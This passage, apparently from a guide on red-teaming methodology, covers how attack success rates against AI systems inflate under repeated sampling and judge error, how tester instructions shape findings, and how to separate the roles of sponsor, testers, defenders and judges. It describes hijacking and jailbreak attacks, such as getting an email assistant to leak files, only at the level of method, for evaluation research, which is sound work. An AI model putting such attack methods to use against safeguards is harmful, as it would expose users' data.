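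Many of the political requests asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign materials for particular groups of voters. A model that says yes and asks for details hasn't yet written any. Other requests asked for advice too general to be much use. Whether the seven borderline cases count as violations depends partly on how broadly one reads the policy's ban on "facilitating" such activities, so another reader might count more. But when most of the items in a test are open to argument, the results can't firmly establish how often a model breaks the rules.

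An organiser can check for this problem by sending every request once without any attack. If many succeed, the system may be weak or the requests may be harmless, and somebody has to read the requests to find out which.

Comparisons between categories are even less reliable. If a model fails more often on hate speech than on crime, it may be worse at handling hate speech, or the hate speech requests may have been harder to resist. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. They would accept the comparison if the requests in both categories came from real use of the product, because the rates would then measure how often each kind of failure happens in practice.

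### What repeated attempts do to the rate

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed the next time. Suppose each attempt at a goal has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

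1 − (1 − p)^K

This grows quickly, even when p is small:

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues use as a case study. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested a new attack method and an established one on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31, respectively. For the new method, they generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it counted as a success. For the established method, they generated only one response per request.

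These numbers can't establish that the new method is better, though it may well be. A goal that is met only once in a hundred tries will almost certainly count as met after 392 attempts and as unmet after one. This is a failure of conceptual coherence because the two rates measure different things, and even a perfect judge would not have made them comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would have been fairer to give the established method 392 attempts too.

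Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone could raise the success rate. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attack methods with a baseline of plain requests. They counted a goal as met if any of a method's roughly 50 attempts worked, but they gave each plain request only one attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 attempts too, on one of the safest models in that study, the success rate reached 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had reached 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had stayed below 0.6.

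The 0.83 should be read with care because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge and set the model to give unusually random answers. They also used the same 160 requests whose harmfulness they question, so the figure doesn't mean that the model did something dangerous for 83 per cent of them. But the published rates are based on those requests too. The result is a good reason for anyone who reports a best-of-50 rate for a new attack to show first that the attack beats asking the plain question 50 times.

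Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of attempts allowed could reverse the ranking of two attack methods. In their original test, the first method succeeded on 64 per cent of goals with up to 25 attempts per goal, and the second succeeded on 32 per cent with one attempt. When both had at most five attempts, the first method's success rate fell to 16 per cent and the second's rose to 66 per cent. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first method could run, so the attempt limit may not explain the whole reversal.

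### Why an average is not enough

The formula applies to one goal at a time, and some goals are much harder than others. On one system, every goal might have a 20 per cent chance of success at each attempt, while on another a fifth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do. Both systems score about 20 per cent with one attempt per goal, but with 49 attempts the first scores nearly 100 per cent and the second still scores 20 per cent.

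Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied how randomly a model chose its words. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20 per cent at most settings, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as randomness increased. With more randomness, more goals went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which barely changes the single-attempt rate but greatly raises the chance that at least one of 49 attempts succeeds.

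When CAISI repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had a 57 per cent chance of success, 25 attempts would make success practically certain, so some of the attacks must have had little or no chance however often CAISI repeated them. Using an average rate in the formula therefore tends to overstate the effect of repetition when some goals are harder to achieve than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models how the chances vary between goals and uses the model to estimate the success rate for larger numbers of attempts.

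Attempts may also depend on one another. A tester who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, while one who sends near-copies of the same failed message may succeed less often. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, recommends reporting the success rate per attempt, the cumulative rate, how much the attempts differed, and what the testers did after an early success.

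Some researchers use the opposite counting rule. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as met only if every attempt succeeds, because it examines how consistently an attack works. An attack that works nine times out of ten would almost always succeed at least once in ten attempts, but would have only about a 35 per cent chance of succeeding in all ten.

The right rule depends on the threat. A thief who can freely send the email assistant a hundred messages needs only one to work, so the company should count the attack as successful if any attempt succeeds. If the support staff would notice and block the sender after three strange messages, the success rate within three attempts is more realistic. A developer who wants to know how often ordinary users will run into a problem needs the rate per attempt. Organisers can calculate all of these figures from the same transcripts, so reporting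 several takes little extra work.

### What judge errors do to the rate

So far we have assumed a perfect judge. Real judges, human or automated, miss some successes and count some failures as successes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it marks as successes.

With one attempt per goal, a proportion α of attempts really succeed and the judge recognises TPR of them. The remaining 1 − α fail, but the judge counts FPR of those as successes too. On average, the reported rate will be:

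expected rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which one judge scores two systems. Attacks really succeed half the time on both, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the responses from each. But it makes different mistakes on the two systems, perhaps because one of them words its refusals in an unusual way:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
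| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For system A, the expected rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For system B, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. System B looks much less safe, although the systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both. The same would happen if two judges with these error rates scored a single system. Reporting only that a judge is "80 per cent accurate" is therefore not enough.

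Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, under a rule-based judge, the attack success rate was 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent, which reversed the order of the two models.

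### Correcting for the judge

If organisers know the judge's error rates, they can work backwards from the reported rate. Rearranging the formula gives:

α = (rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For system A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5. For system B, it gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5. The correction recovers the true value for both systems, so the apparent difference between them disappears.

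The method dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, where the algebra is the same. To estimate the judge's error rates, people label a sample of responses and compare their labels with the judge's. In one of the paper's examples, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 reports a rate of 0.3. It would report the same rate even if nothing had succeeded, so the corrected rate is zero.

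In that example, estimating the true rate to a range ten percentage points wide takes about 200 human-labelled responses, even if the judge has scored an unlimited number. Lee and colleagues also found that, on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots, human labels alone gave more precise estimates than any of the seven AI judges they examined. For a small exercise like the email assistant's, it may be simplest for people to read every transcript.

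The correction can also make an estimate less accurate. Suppose the company measures the judge's error rates on system A and, to save money, uses them for system B as well. B's corrected rate becomes (0.60 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60, or about 0.73. This is too high by 0.23, compared with 0.10 for the uncorrected rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that borrowed error rates can reverse a comparison, making the worse model appear better with high statistical confidence. The risk is greatest when TPR − FPR is small, because the formula divides by this difference, which magnifies any error. In a case study with biology questions, the difference for one judge was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Fiedler advises checking the judge separately on each model and treating every estimate with caution if the difference is small. Chouldechova and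 colleagues likewise want judge performance reported for each system and each attack method.

### When many attempts meet a fallible judge

Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly marks 1 per cent of failed attempts as successes. If its mistakes are independent and each goal gets 50 attempts, it will count about 39.5 per cent of goals as met even if every attempt fails. With 392 attempts per goal, the figure rises to 98 per cent. Both figures come from the same formula as before, with the judge's false positive rate in place of p.

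They sent a Llama 2 model each of their 50 harmful requests 100 times, in the original wording and at a common default setting. No request had succeeded when sent once. After 100 attempts, the success rate was 100 per cent according to the check for refusal phrases, 80 per cent according to a trained classifier and 50 per cent according to the AI judge that looked for a specific and convincing answer. A researcher who read the responses informally estimated the rate at about 42 per cent. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Even so, the lower figures suggest that a model's first refusal is a poor guide to what it will do if someone keeps asking.

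*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 responses that one automated judge had marked as harmful. The labelers found only 1,437 of them harmful, even though they counted any response in which the model tried to comply, including those with instructions that would not have worked. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other automated judges did little better than chance. An attack that relied on generating large numbers of responses had the highest success rate before the paper corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

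These responses were harder to judge than most because the researchers left out everything the first judge had marked as safe, including plain refusals. The results therefore show that a response flagged as harmful should be checked again, especially if it is the only one flagged in thousands of attempts, but not that automated judges are useless in general. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. Whoever does the judging, organisers should measure the error rate of the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best of many responses.

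Low violation rates are also vulnerable to judge error. When Scale AI tested six models on 1,849 cyber misuse prompts in September 2026, an AI judge found violations in fewer than 1 per cent of responses from the two best models. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless responses would produce a similar rate even if none of the responses were violations.

### What to report, and when to leave out the rate

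Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the accompanying code. Researchers can rarely fix this afterwards unless they have kept very detailed logs. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing records were not enough.

Besides the details any reproducible finding needs, Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording the stopping rule and the exact version of the judge. They also recommend reporting the result for each goal, so that readers can see which goals succeed without any attack. The report should, in their view, include a baseline of plain requests with as many attempts as the attack had. For the email assistant, the company could replace "4 per cent" with a statement like this: "We planted 100 confidential files and sent up to 20 emails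 to obtain each one, with the outgoing-mail filter on. The contents of four files reached an outside address, and a member of staff checked every case." A reader could compare that with next year's result, or see why the two differ.

Results for individual goals also show how serious the successful attacks were. CAISI's five tasks ranged from making an agent send a harmless email to making it steal a user's largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom note. The 57 per cent average gives all five tasks equal weight. CAISI points out that data theft deserves attention even if its success rate is low.

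Many exercises don't need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming that produces numbers for comparison, and say that some exercises neither can nor should produce measurements. If the company only wants to know whether the assistant can leak a file, one confirmed leak is enough, however many attempts the testers needed.

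## Writing the instructions for testers

Testers mostly find the failures they look for, and the organiser's instructions partly determine where they look. Suppose the company with the email assistant hires two teams and gives them the same hours, judge and rule for counting attempts. It tells one team to make the assistant misbehave and the other to get a confidential file sent to an outside address. The teams will probably report different failures and success rates.

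Psychologists use the term "framing effect" for a similar phenomenon, in which people respond differently to the same problem depending on how it is presented. Feffer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether red-teaming instructions have such an effect. They reviewed the instructions from earlier work and then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions.

### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

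Of the 228 exercises and methods in the review, 38 used human attackers and 190 were automated. The researchers sorted the differences between instructions into thirteen dimensions, which the table groups under four questions for the organiser. They could use only public material, and some organisers had withheld their instructions to prevent misuse or had never described them.

| Question | Dimension | Range |
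|---|---|---|
| What should testers look for? | Domain specificity | From any harmful behaviour to one named area, such as medicine |
| | Definitions of harm | From none to several categories with criteria for each |
| | Examples | From none to complete attacks |
| | Length | From one line to several hundred words |
| Who tests what? | Expertise | From no requirement to licensed professionals |
| | Target and access | From a chat window to direct software access to an AI agent |
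| | Role | From prompting only to separate prompting, judging and reporting roles |
| Under what conditions? | Activity guidelines | From lists of forbidden actions to orders to ignore ethical constraints |
| | Resource limits | From thirty minutes to two weeks, or a fixed number of queries |
| | Synchronisation | From everyone in one room to each tester working alone |
| | Incentives | From fixed pay or prizes to appeals to help make AI safe |
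| What happens to the results? | Evaluation | From flagging bad responses afterwards to a score after every attempt |
| | Format | From free text to a fixed template |

Two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm can differ on nearly all of these. Anthropic told crowdworkers that their goal was to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested some topics. Meta asked its crowdworkers for offensive language and defined three kinds: hate speech, personal attacks and profanity.

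Instructions for people also differ from instructions for AI attackers. People usually get a goal, perhaps some suggestions, and a list of things they must not do. In one exercise, security professionals were told not to delete any data, but to document whether they could have. AI attackers usually get a role to play, such as expert red teamer, and are often told that no ethical rules apply, because they might otherwise refuse. An organiser who uses both people and AI attackers will need two versions of the instructions, and should check that both describe the same task.

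NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers*, a briefing for human testers, states their goal in one line: induce the application to fail its "test packet redlines". Testers who know the red lines know what matters to the organiser, but can still choose how to cross them. The word "induce" also distinguishes red teaming from the programme's field testing, which examines what happens under regular use.

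### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues used five real instructions for human testers as templates in their experiment. The instructions came from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each template for three domains of risk: harm to people's autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm.

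The instructions covered each domain at three levels of specificity. The low level named only the domain, such as autonomy harm. The medium level named a narrower harm within it, such as the loss of intellectual property. The high level added one concrete goal, such as getting the AI to produce a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. Combining five templates, three domains and three levels produced 45 sets of instructions. Each rewrite changed the template's subject but kept most of its structure. For example, Anthropic's original encouraged testers to be creative and offered four sample topics, and a version about autonomy did the same with four new topics.

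The tester was also a language model. It wrote 100 opening prompts from each set of instructions, and an automated method refined them against five publicly downloadable models, producing 22,500 attacks. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each response from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success. Some responses failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812 for the analysis.

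| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity | Low 0.183, medium 0.161, high 0.173 |
| Length | Short 0.180, medium 0.149, long 0.192 |
| Examples | With 0.217, without 0.144 |
| Definitions of harm | With 0.151, without 0.187 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the overall figures for specificity obscure differences between domains. The success rate fell from 0.192 at low specificity to 0.153 at high specificity for autonomy, and from 0.146 to 0.125 for physical harm. It recovered only for psychological harm, from 0.160 at medium specificity to 0.227 at high specificity. Advice to "be specific" or "keep it broad" would therefore have been wrong for at least one domain.

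Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge, while long ones give it material for building a convincing scenario. Medium-length instructions may restrict it without helping much. This guess is reasonable, but only a few sample attacks support it.

The researchers also compared the effect of the instructions with that of the target model. They estimated that a typical change of risk domain shifts the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target model by a factor of 1.31. If the success rate started at 17 per cent, the first change would raise it to about 20 per cent and the second to about 21 per cent. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the choice of system.

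That conclusion holds for these five models, which were similar in how easily testers could break them. When the researchers added a much better defended commercial model, the factor for a typical change of target rose to about 5.7 (converted from their reported figures). An organiser's choice between a weakly and a strongly defended model is therefore likely to matter far more than the instructions.

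### Weak points in the evidence

The result for specificity is the strongest of the four because the researchers assigned the level of specificity and used every template at every level. But the harm changed along with the level. Moving from autonomy to copyright changes the subject, and moving from physical harm in general to making a particular poison makes the request much more dangerous. With only one narrower harm and one concrete goal per domain, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of specificity from the effect of asking for something that models are more likely to refuse.

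The researchers recorded the length of the rewritten instructions and whether they had examples or definitions, but didn't assign these properties, so an apparent effect of any of them may be due to something else about the templates. Only the Anthropic and AI Security Institute templates had examples, and only the Meta and AI Security Institute templates had definitions. Under Meta's template, testers also had to avoid clearly offensive wording and keep messages to 30 words. One opening prompt the attacker wrote from it was "I'm feeling really maxed out." A prompt like that is unlikely to produce anything harmful, whether or not the instructions include a definition.

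The Gray Swan template, which had no examples, was poorly suited to the task because it was originally written for security professionals attacking computer systems. One prompt based on it asked a chatbot to check whether a roof hatch opens without a key. Such prompts may have made the instructions without examples look less effective than they would be for a suitable task. The automated method refined these opening prompts before the final count, but they were a poor starting point.

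Feffer and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with commercial frontier models, which they don't name, and report that the main patterns held. The details are less reassuring:

- **A frontier model as the attacker.** Specificity and length still had significant effects. Examples and definitions did not (p = 0.083 and 0.182) as long as the analysis allowed for other differences between the templates. They became significant when the researchers removed that allowance. Their reason was that, with only five templates, the allowance competes with the two properties to explain the same differences. This is true, but without the allowance the analysis may credit examples and definitions with effects that belong to something else in the templates.
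- **A frontier model as the target.** Length was the strongest predictor in the main experiment, but had no significant effect on this model taken alone (p = 0.328). The other three properties did, two of them only just.

The tests also use thousands of responses from only 45 sets of instructions, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The four properties together explained about 6 per cent of the variation in outcomes. One AI judge scored everything, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that another judge could have produced completely different rates.

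For anyone briefing a human team, the most important limitation is that the experiment had no human testers. A person can ask what an instruction means, get bored with it or quietly ignore it. The researchers say that simulations are no substitute for studies with people. Their experiment gives good reason to think that instructions affect what an automated attacker finds, but it is too weak to support a rule such as "add examples and leave out definitions".

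### When a higher success rate is worse information

Such a rule would be doubtful even if the effects were certain, because exercises seldom aim for the highest possible success rate. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks in the physical domain succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time with the broadest instructions and 5.3 per cent with the most specific. If the sponsor wants to know whether the model will help someone make the poison, the lower figure is much more relevant, because broad instructions let the attacker look for whichever physical harm was easiest to produce.

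The rate also doesn't show how serious the failures were, as in CAISI's hijacking tests. One prompt asked GLM-5.2 to fill in a branding form for an energy drink by copying Red Bull's name and logo. The model complied, and the judge marked the response as harmful. Instructions that lead testers to many failures like this will look more productive than instructions that lead them to one dangerous failure.

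The rate also doesn't measure how varied the failures are, which matters most in an open search. Giving testers examples may be especially harmful in such a search because people copy them. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 collections of test questions for language models, nearly all of them written by crowdworkers who had first seen sample questions. On average, 73 per cent of the samples for a collection shared a pattern, such as opening with "how long". About 61 per cent of the questions the workers then wrote had the same pattern.

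The samples might simply have reflected the task, so Parmar and colleagues ran a small experiment. Ten participants wrote questions for two of the collections, with and without samples in the instructions:

| | With samples | Without samples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about duration that used "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Questions about references in a text that used "what is the name" | 32% | 8% |
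| Different patterns, duration task | 4 | 10 |
| Different patterns, reference task | 5 | 9 |

The result fits the concern that a tester who sees one clever attack will keep writing variations of it. However, ten people writing harmless questions are weak evidence about red teamers, and new wording does not always mean a new idea. Giving testers more examples may not help, since copying was strongest in some of the collections with many examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend keeping a varied pool of examples and showing each person a different random selection, which a red team could easily do.

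### Definitions for testers and for judges

A definition of harm might lower the success rate by stopping testers from submitting responses that aren't failures, which would make the results more accurate. But it could also lower the rate by making testers cautious or narrowing their search. Feffer and colleagues suggest that, with AI, a formal definition may also trigger a safety refusal. Their experiment can't show whether definitions made the findings more accurate, because the judge used a general rubric about "ethical, legal, or safety guidelines" that did not include the definitions from the instructions.

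Judges need a definition even if testers would find more without one. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2024) asked 15 practitioners at IBM to write criteria for AI judges. One task was to judge whether an invitation to an office Christmas party was inclusive. Some participants decided that an inclusive email should mention many holidays, while others thought it should mention none. One took "inclusive" to be about money and checked that the gift exchange stayed within a $40 budget. Judges could follow these criteria correctly and still give opposite verdicts on the same email.

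The participants also struggled with how specific to be. Many added so much detail that their criteria suited one article's summary but not another's. Others wrote something as vague as "the email is inclusive" and left the AI judge to decide what that meant. Some changed their own expected answers after reading the judge's explanation. The study was small and did not involve attacks, so it can't establish which kind of instruction finds more failures. But it suggests that organisers should test a definition on several different responses before the exercise, then keep it fixed.

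The organiser can give testers a sentence or two from the definition about the outcome that counts, and give judges the full version with borderline cases. The two versions must agree, or testers will spend time on failures that the judges reject.

### Broad and narrow instructions for people

There is little direct evidence on how broad a human red team's instructions should be. Feffer and colleagues mention psychological experiments, beginning in 1957, in which telling people to "be creative" made their answers more creative. Later studies found that the effect varied with the task and the rest of the instructions. Adding those words to a red team's briefing takes almost no effort, but someone still has to decide what the team should explore.

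Software testers have faced the same choice for longer. In exploratory testing, they learn about the product and design their tests as they go. *Exploratory Testing* (2017) proposes a scale of instructions, from freestyle to fully scripted. It reports that exploratory testing has been more effective in practice than scripted testing, although critics argue that defects found this way are hard to reproduce. According to *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (2017), the more an organiser puts into the instructions, the less freedom the tester has to explore.

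A test charter, which is a short brief for one session, falls between the two extremes. According to *Checklists to Support Test Charter Design in Exploratory Testing* (2017), a charter sets the mission, what to test, how to test it and the limitations, but does not list individual test cases. This seems a good model for red teams that want to explore one kind of failure. A team comparing two systems would need something closer to a script, to keep the attack goals the same for both.

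### A worked example

Suppose the company worries that its email assistant sometimes confuses one recipient with another. It sets up a copy of the assistant with invented staff and invented messages, so no mistake can hurt anyone. A first draft of the instructions might read:

> Red team the email assistant. Try to make it send messages to the wrong people. For example, ask it to write to Sam when there are two Sams in the address book.

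A revised version, in the style of a charter, might read:

> Play an employee with a lot of email to get through. Find situations where the assistant addresses a message to someone the employee did not mean. Drafts count as well as sent messages. It is not a failure if the assistant asks which person you mean. Spend the first hour on anything you like and the second on the situation printed on your card. Do not edit the address book. Save every conversation, even if nothing goes wrong. Report any other problem you notice on a separate form.

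Each tester's card describes a different situation, such as a reply to a long conversation, a colleague who has changed departments or a message to a mailing list.

| Change | What it would probably steer testers toward |
|---|---|
| "Red team" becomes "play an employee" | Ordinary requests, and away from elaborate tricks that no employee would try |
| "Send" becomes "address", and drafts count | Mistakes that a busy employee might approve without noticing |
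| A clarifying question is not a failure | Real mix-ups, and away from easy successes with deliberately vague requests |
| The example about Sam disappears | Causes other than shared first names, though some testers may take longer to get started |
| A free hour comes before the card | Ideas of their own, before the organiser's suggestions narrow the search |
| Every tester has a different card | A wider range of situations across the team |
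| Other problems go on a separate form | Reporting surprises without mixing them into the success rate |

Testers would probably succeed less often with the revised version than with the first, since the trick with the two Sams may work nearly every time. But they should find more causes for the developers to fix.

The judges get a longer page of instructions. It covers, for example, whether to count a message that reaches the right person but is also copied to a stranger, and what to do if the tester's request would have confused a human assistant too.

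These effects are predictions, and the company can test them with little extra work. It could randomly give each version of the instructions to half of the testers, have the same judges score both groups without knowing which version each tester had, and compare the number of distinct causes found as well as the success rates.

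## Separating the roles of sponsor, tester, defender and referee

When the company compares its two sets of instructions, someone has to record which version each tester had and keep that record from the judges. Most exercises need a similar arrangement, in which people know different things and nobody judges a question they have a stake in.

### Six roles

An exercise on the email assistant needs people to fill six roles:

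- **The sponsor** owns the question and the decision that depends on the answer, such as whether to launch. The sponsor has to know what the test will leave out, but shouldn't see a running score while there is still time to move the threshold. Without a sponsor, the findings go to people who can't act on them.
- **The control team** runs and referees the exercise. It decides when to pause, settles disputes about the rules and approves any help for either side. It has to know both sides' plans, so the restriction is on what it passes on. If nobody referees, the two sides have to settle disputes themselves. If the sponsor referees, the rules may change when the results look bad.
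- **The testers** decide how to attack, within the rules. They need to know the goal and whatever the attacker in the threat model would know, but not what result the sponsor hopes for. If the only testers are the people who built the safeguards, they will probably miss the weaknesses they missed the first time.
- **The defenders** build and operate the safeguards, and decide how to respond to anything suspicious. They need the information they would have on a normal day. If the exercise is supposed to test their response, they must not know when it will happen. If nobody plays this role, the exercise can show whether the assistant leaks a file but not whether anyone would notice.
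- **The judges** decide whether each attempt met the definition of success. They need the full definition and the full transcript, but not the tester's name. Testers who judge their own attempts may count doubtful ones as successes, and defenders may do the opposite.
- **The fix owner** decides how to repair each weakness, and by when. This person needs the whole finding, but usually only after testing ends, because a repair halfway through changes the target system. Without a fix owner, the weakness may stay where it is. A fix owner who also judges has a reason to dismiss findings that would be expensive to repair.

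### How European banks divide the work

Financial regulators have turned similar roles into detailed rules. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) from the European Central Bank (ECB) describes how banks and other financial firms should stage realistic cyberattacks on their own live systems, a practice it calls threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming. EU law requires banks that regulators class as significant to run tests of this kind at least every three years, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

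The bank's board appoints a control team lead, who picks the rest of the control team. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the team should be as small as possible while still having the skills and authority to manage the test. It must work separately from the attackers and the defenders. The defenders, or "blue team", are everyone else at the bank and its suppliers. They don't know a test is under way, so the bank can learn how well they detect and respond to an unexpected attack.

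Two more groups prepare the attack. The threat intelligence provider, always an outside firm, studies who might want to attack the bank, how such attackers work and what they could find out about it. It proposes scenarios, and the control team lead selects at least three. The red team testers, who usually also come from outside, turn these into a plan and attack for at least twelve weeks. They try to capture "flags", objectives such as getting confidential data out of a particular system. One likely benefit of separating the two groups is that the testers can't simply choose the scenarios that suit their own skills. The ECB isn't separating them for secrecy, since they share information throughout.

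The public authority running the scheme assigns a test manager, who approves the attack plan but isn't accountable for how the test turns out. The test manager can refuse to recognise a test if, for example, somebody cheats or the test doesn't stay secret. The bank may continue the test to learn from it, but it receives no certificate, and authorities in other countries won't recognise the test. The ECB also strongly encourages authorities to keep the bank's supervisors out of the team that manages tests. A bank will probably be more open about its weaknesses with someone who doesn't also regulate it.

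Because the test is secret, defenders who notice the attack will treat it as real and might shut down critical servers or call the police. The control team therefore includes people senior enough to hear about alarms as staff escalate them. The ECB wants them to let the response to most alarms continue, since the bank is testing how it responds to an attack as well as how well it keeps attackers out. They should step in only if the response would damage the business or wrongly involve outsiders.

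If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, so they can spend the remaining weeks on the next stage. The test manager must approve the leg-up, and the testers must list it in their report so a reader can tell how far they got without help. The ECB advises against giving testers the flag itself or switching off a security control as a leg-up.

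When the attack is over, the control team tells the defenders about it. Both sides write reports and go through the attack together, step by step. The bank then draws up a repair plan rather than receiving a pass or fail grade. The plan lists the cause of each weakness, who is responsible for fixing it, and the risk of leaving it alone.

The ECB bases its guidance on experience from numerous earlier tests. It gives convincing reasons for each separation, but it doesn't support them with measurements or compare tests that kept the roles apart with tests that didn't.

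### What carries over to AI models

An AI developer could adopt much of this with little change. It can appoint a small control team, ask someone other than the testers to propose scenarios, log every leg-up the testers receive, and decide in advance who will be responsible for fixes.

The practice of keeping a test secret from the defenders applies only partly to AI. A filter blocks the same messages whether or not staff know about the test, so a developer testing only the model and its filters loses little by telling them. But many safeguards involve people. Staff who review suspicious accounts may look harder during a test they know about, and engineers who see the testers' prompts may block those exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. If the developer also wants to measure how these people respond, the control team should keep the test dates and accounts to itself.

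The ECB's advice against switching off security controls doesn't suit AI safeguard tests, which need an unguarded version for comparison. Removing the defences of a live payment system would be reckless, but a developer can remove a model's safeguards on a private copy that uses invented data and run the same attack a thousand times without endangering a customer.

TIBER-EU has no separate judge, presumably because it is usually clear whether the testers captured a flag. It is often less clear whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded, so an AI exercise needs judges who are neither testers nor defenders.

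Threat intelligence is also less dependable for AI developers than for banks. Banks have a long record of real attacks, and the ECB lets at most one of the three scenarios depart from what known attackers do. A developer whose model has a new ability has no such record, and may have to base most of its scenarios on informed guesses.

The timetable would need the biggest change. The ECB estimates that a full test takes about 60 weeks from the first letter to the final certificate, and a developer may well have replaced its model by then.

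### A war game with a script

In the summer of 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million war game that combined computer simulation with live troops. In a scenario set in 2007, a blue team of 350 people played the United States and a red team of 90 played an unnamed enemy. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs what happened from the official report and interviews with most of the senior officials involved.

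The sponsor was US Joint Forces Command, which wanted to try out new ideas about using better information to fight wars quickly. Its commander, General Buck Kernan, chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general with a reputation for deviousness, to lead the red team, and promised "free play" in which red could win. The exercise directive's stated purpose, however, was to "demonstrate and assess" the new way of fighting, and these aims can conflict. To assess an idea, the organisers have to be willing to let it fail, but a demonstration in front of Congress and the press, with thousands of troops waiting for their turn, has to run to the end.

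Blue began by sending red an ultimatum demanding surrender. Van Riper assumed an attack would follow and decided to strike first. As the American fleet entered the Gulf, red fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the ships. The fleet's defences couldn't cope with so many targets at once. By Zenko's count, 19 ships sank, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper remembered it taking five or ten minutes.

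Kernan told the referees to refloat the ships because real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise a landing, which they couldn't do while the fleet was sunk. The referees then forbade red to fire on the aircraft carrying the troops and told it to place its air defences in the open, where blue could destroy them.

Van Riper set out his objections in a report that he finished three days before the exercise ended, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Many of them concern people doing somebody else's job:

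- The exercise director began sending orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff, so the red commander no longer commanded.
- A senior adviser to the blue team took control of where red kept its chemical weapons.
- When blue couldn't gather enough strength to capture four islands, the referees had red's troops on two of them surrender.
- The referees gave blue the information for a commando raid. They later worked backwards to connect the raid to a new planning database, one of the things the exercise was supposed to assess. Blue's commander had already praised the raid as a sign that the database worked.

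Van Riper rated how much each restriction mattered, and judged that the biased mock news broadcasts, for instance, would have only a minor effect on the assessment. His report is still one side's account, and Zenko points out that Van Riper distrusted the new ideas before the exercise began and set out to expose them.

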